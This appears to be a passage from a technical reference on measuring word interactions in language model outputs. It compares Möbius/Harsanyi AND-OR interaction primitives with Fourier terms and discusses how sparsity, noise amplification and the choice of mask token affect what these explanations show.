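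The correction helps mainly with fewer than 30 inputs. Its possible error grows quickly with the size of the group, so it needs many more than 10,000 calls for three-way interactions among 100 pieces. Thies and colleagues recommend leaving the correction out for long prompts, in which case the measured interactions are again those of the trees.

We can check an interaction without using the trees. The average mixed difference for a group S, over random settings of the other pieces, equals (−2)^|S| · F(S). For the four words in the trolley example, each setting of the other pieces takes 16 calls to the model. This check would show whether the interaction is large in the model itself, but it can't find interactions that the trees missed.

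### Sparse Harsanyi interactions

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University makes the stronger claim that neural networks rely on a small number of interactions, and that these can be treated as the basic patterns in a network's reasoning. In an early experiment, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled into Symbolic Concepts?*, computed Möbius coefficients for OPT-1.3B. Their example is "he is a green hand", where "green" and "hand" together should make "beginner" more likely. They found that the strongest 50 to 200 terms closely matched the scores of all the masked versions of a sentence.

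Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, tried to prove that such short lists should be expected. Their proof assumes that interactions among the largest sets of words are zero, that the average score rises as more words are present, and that it doesn't fall too steeply when words are missing. They tested three language models on 1,000 sentences, treating ten words in each sentence as inputs. The average score rose as required in 85% to 90% of the sentences. In those sentences, an average of 29 to 51 of the 1,024 terms were at least 5% as large as the largest.

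Ren and colleagues also list cases where the argument fails, including the "at least one" function. Mingjie Li and Zhang deal with this case in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) by adding OR terms to the AND terms. An AND term counts if all its words are present, and an OR term counts if at least one is. The "at least one" function then needs only one OR term. In the language of this reference, AND terms come from anchoring at the fully masked prompt and OR terms from anchoring at the full prompt.

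The newest results use both kinds of term. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) studied language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, along with image and 3D models. For the language models, they divided each prompt into ten words or phrases, which gives about 2,000 possible terms. The average number of strong terms ranged from 10 to 79 across all the models, with no clear dependence on model size. The 100 strongest terms predicted the scores of all maskings with an R² of 0.997. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) also reports a close match with the top 3% to 5% of terms.

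### What sparsity does and doesn't establish

*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) treats this close match as evidence that the interactions are basic patterns in a model's reasoning. But the full set of Möbius terms matches any function exactly, even a table of random numbers, so the only empirical finding is that a few terms are enough for a close match. This is true of more than one kind of term. SPEX describes scores with a few Fourier terms, and Zhang's group uses a few AND and OR terms. These lists can differ for the same prompt and model, so a close match alone can't show that either list describes the model's reasoning.

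The procedure also favors short lists of terms. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) explains that the procedure splits every score into an AND part and an OR part, and chooses the split by penalizing the size of the terms. It also removes small amounts of supposed noise. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) confirms that the lists are sparser than the original Möbius coefficients.

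This freedom can cost us minimality. The additive function m1 + m2 is also the sum of an AND term and an OR term on both words:

m1 + m2 = (1 if both are present) + (1 if at least one is present).

Each version has two terms with coefficients of 1, so a penalty on their total size gives the additive version no advantage. An AND-OR explanation may therefore include two interactions for a function that has none.

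A more practical objection to Möbius coefficients is that they amplify noise. A Möbius coefficient for k words adds and subtracts 2^k scores, so if each score has an independent error, the error's standard deviation grows by a factor of 2^(k/2). For ten words, an error of 0.01 in each score becomes 0.32. A Fourier coefficient averages the scores, which reduces the same error to 0.0003. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, 2024) gave a method for finding Möbius coefficients from few queries. Kang and colleagues say it failed in practice because of noise, and that this is why SPEX uses Fourier terms. Ren and colleagues acknowledge the same problem, which the noise removal is meant to solve.

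Some evidence suggests that the terms reflect more than the fitting procedure. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B and a DeepSeek model shared many terms on the same prompts, especially terms for single words and pairs. The terms are less stable from one prompt to another, so a list for one prompt can't serve as a description of the model. Shen and colleagues compared the terms for similar sentences and found an average similarity of 0.57 for the five strongest terms and 0.42 for the 30 strongest.

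### The effect of the mask

Every term above depends on what replaces the missing words. Shen and colleagues use the padding token, which normally fills empty space, because they consider it meaningless. Kang and colleagues use the token for unknown words. A model may respond differently to these two tokens, and neither response has to match its response to a sentence without the word.

A toy model shows how much this can matter. Suppose the model assigns a number to each word and multiplies them, and the two words in the prompt have the values 2 and 3. If the mask has the value c, the Möbius coefficient for the pair is

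(2 − c)·(3 − c).

This is 6 if c is 0, −0.25 if c is 2.5, and 0 if c is 3. In the last case, replacing the second word with the mask changes nothing, so the on-off function has no interaction even though the model multiplies its inputs.

The choice of mask can also favour short lists. Ren and colleagues mention their group's earlier work, which used sparsity to define the best baseline values. If we choose the mask because it gives few strong terms, finding few strong terms is no longer independent evidence about the model.

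Still, if the mask is an ordinary token that could stand in any position, an interaction that is exactly present for one mask is also an interaction of the model. This is because the on-off function is then the model's function restricted to two values per position. Any sum that represents the model also represents the restricted function, so every group in the prompt's minimal structure is contained in a group in the model's. An interaction that is absent for one mask may still appear with another mask or in another prompt.
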